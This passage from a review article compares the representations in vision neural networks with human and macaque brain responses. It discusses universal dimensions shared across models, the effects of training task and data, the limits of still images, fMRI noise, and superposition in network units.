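A network dimension that differs from human ones could be a peculiarity of one network or common to many. In May 2026, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined this in 162 vision models. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 object images as

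S = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two images' activations and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then found 50 non-negative dimensions for each model such that

S ≈ WWᵀ.

Here each row of W lists the strengths of the 50 dimensions in one image, so two images are similar if the same dimensions are strong in both.

Each model's dimensions were paired one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine similarity of its pairs, corrected for the similarity expected by chance. Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed only at 0.84, so the highest score was about 64% of what was achievable.

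Online participants labelled 1,059 representative dimensions:

| Universality | Semantic or mixed | No clear meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 4% |
| Low | Not stated | 78% |

People can therefore name most of the dimensions that models share. These dimensions also tend to group images by kind of object, for example by putting all pictures of dogs together, whereas values on model-specific dimensions vary more among pictures of the same kind of object.

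This is compatible with the visual bias in the earlier study, which compared the share of semantic dimensions in networks and people. A network can have fewer semantic dimensions than people, even if the ones it has recur in other networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues also found that removing a model-specific dimension changed a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area in the ventral stream. The correlation between universality and prediction accuracy was 0.74 for these recordings and 0.76 for human odd-one-out choices. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions was consistently but only slightly better at predicting the human choices, with 42% correct compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

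The method starts from distances between images, so rotating a model's units would not change the dimensions it finds. A universal dimension is therefore a pattern of similarity that many models share, and it need not have its own unit in any of them.

### Training data and task

Networks may differ from brains because they learn from the wrong data or for the wrong purpose. Training matters, since it roughly doubled AlexNet's linear prediction scores in all three streams. The task seems to matter less, at least among tasks that use photographs. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) used PCA to find more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with different starting weights, designs or tasks. They then measured how well other networks' activations and people's fMRI responses could predict each dimension.

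Most dimensions were specific to one network, and fMRI responses predicted them poorly. The few dimensions that networks shared were the most closely related to brain responses. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how closely it was related to brain responses was 0.65 across different designs and 0.68 across different tasks. Part of this correlation arose because both measures favour dimensions with high variance, but correlations of 0.40 and 0.32 remained after accounting for PCA rank. Chen and Bonner found few dimensions that were closely related to brain responses but appeared only with a particular design or task. Keeping only a network's most universal dimensions, ten or fewer, preserved most of its RSA similarity to the brain.

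We can learn more from this result about where networks and brains agree than about where they differ. The analysis starts from dimensions in networks, so it cannot find a concept that the brain represents but every network lacks.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues also found no reliable effect on universality from architecture, model size or the choice between two versions of ImageNet. However, in one set of 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric or two-dimensional tasks. In another small set, a network trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, about half that of networks trained on varied objects. A narrow task or narrow training data can therefore leave a network with fewer shared concepts.

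### Still photographs

None of these comparisons shows what a network might learn from movement. The brain's lateral and dorsal streams respond to motion and support action, but a photograph can only imply motion and action. Marvi and colleagues suggest that networks trained on video may fit the brain's responses to motion better.

Work on the macaque dorsal stream gives this suggestion some support. *STSBench* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared networks trained on video either to recognise actions or to estimate self-motion. Its conclusion was that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. The choice of training task may therefore matter more for the dorsal stream than the results from photographs suggest, although this evidence comes from monkeys and relies on a different measure of fit.

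Still photographs also limit the brain data. If part of the dorsal stream responds to the direction of a moving object, photographs may hardly activate it, and no factorisation could recover that component from the responses. Training a network on video would not solve this if people in the scanner still saw only photographs. Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of the lateral and dorsal streams would require more varied images and tasks.

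### Measurement noise

Noise could lower the apparent agreement between a network and the brain even if both represented the same concepts. Wasserman and colleagues report that many voxels in the Natural Scenes Dataset have a weak signal relative to their noise, and that their network's predictions for those voxels were often close to zero. As a result, when they trained one SAE on both measured and predicted responses, fewer components were active for the predicted responses than for the measured ones.

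SCA may be especially sensitive to noise because it uses only the strongest component for each image. Suppose noise changes the strongest component for 30% of images. Two images that should share a strongest component will then both keep it only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Marvi and colleagues averaged over 50 runs to reduce the algorithm's randomness, but rerunning it on the same data does not remove scanner noise. They do not describe correcting the SCA scores for the noise ceiling.

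Noise alone is still unlikely to explain the differences between streams. It should also make linear prediction worse, but linear prediction was at least as good for the lateral and dorsal streams as for the ventral one. To explain the SCA results, noise would have to disrupt the ranking of components in those two streams much more than it disrupts the prediction of individual voxels.

It also cannot readily explain the difference between people's semantic dimensions and networks' visual ones. That comparison used no brain data, and the human dimensions explained 91% of the variance in similarity that could be explained given how inconsistent people's choices were.

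### Superposition

Brains and networks might also represent the same concepts but combine them differently in their units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how this would lower scores on measures that match units one to one. Suppose the strengths of all concepts are independent and have equal variance. If one system has a unit that responds only to faces and another has a unit that responds equally to faces, food and text, the correlation between the two units is 1/√3 = 0.58. With n concepts mixed equally, it is 1/√n.

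Even systems that mix the same number of concepts can match poorly. If one combines concepts 1 and 2 in a unit and the other combines concepts 2 and 3, the correlation between the units is 0.5. Longon and colleagues prove that separating the concepts would raise the score to 1 if each image contains few enough concepts, the mixtures meet certain mathematical conditions, and the separation is exact.

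Longon and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of small networks trained on 64 known features, each present in 10% of examples. The two networks in a pair differed only in their starting weights, but almost every unit's correlation with its best match in the other network was below 0.5. The researchers then trained an SAE on each network and compared the codes instead of the units. Agreement rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units but fell for networks with eight, possibly because these had learned fewer features in common.

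Results for full-sized networks were less consistent. For two ResNet50s with different starting weights, SAE codes agreed better than units did in a deep layer but worse in a middle one. For two vision transformers, SAE codes agreed better than units in both layers.

Longon and colleagues then used SAE codes from networks to predict fMRI responses in the ventral stream. For one person, prediction improved by 13.9% with ResNet50 and 3.5% with the vision transformer. They report highly consistent patterns in three other people. They did not train SAEs on the brain responses because they considered the available data too limited.

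Separating concepts helps linear prediction because superposition can leave a concept with no exact decoding direction, as in the earlier example of sky, boat and tree in two units. Linear prediction can undo any rotation of the units, but it can't recover such a concept exactly. Suppose a voxel responds only to sky, and the researcher shows equal numbers of images with sky, boat, tree and none of them. The best weighted sum of the two units, plus a constant, explains 89% of the variance in the voxel's response. A code with a separate entry for sky would explain all of it.

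The improvement in real networks does not prove that superposition was the cause. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may construct new features instead of separating existing ones, and that nobody has shown whether brains use superposition. When they used SAE codes for both networks in a linear prediction, scores were usually lower than with the original units. They think this happened because the two SAEs' errors added up.

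Superposition in a network also cannot by itself explain why AlexNet matches the ventral stream better than the lateral and dorsal streams, because Marvi and colleagues compared the same AlexNet activations with all three. Superposition could explain the difference if AlexNet mixes the concepts relevant to the lateral and dorsal streams more heavily, or if those streams mix their own concepts differently. Longon and colleagues tested only the ventral stream, so whether separating AlexNet's concepts would reduce the difference is unknown.
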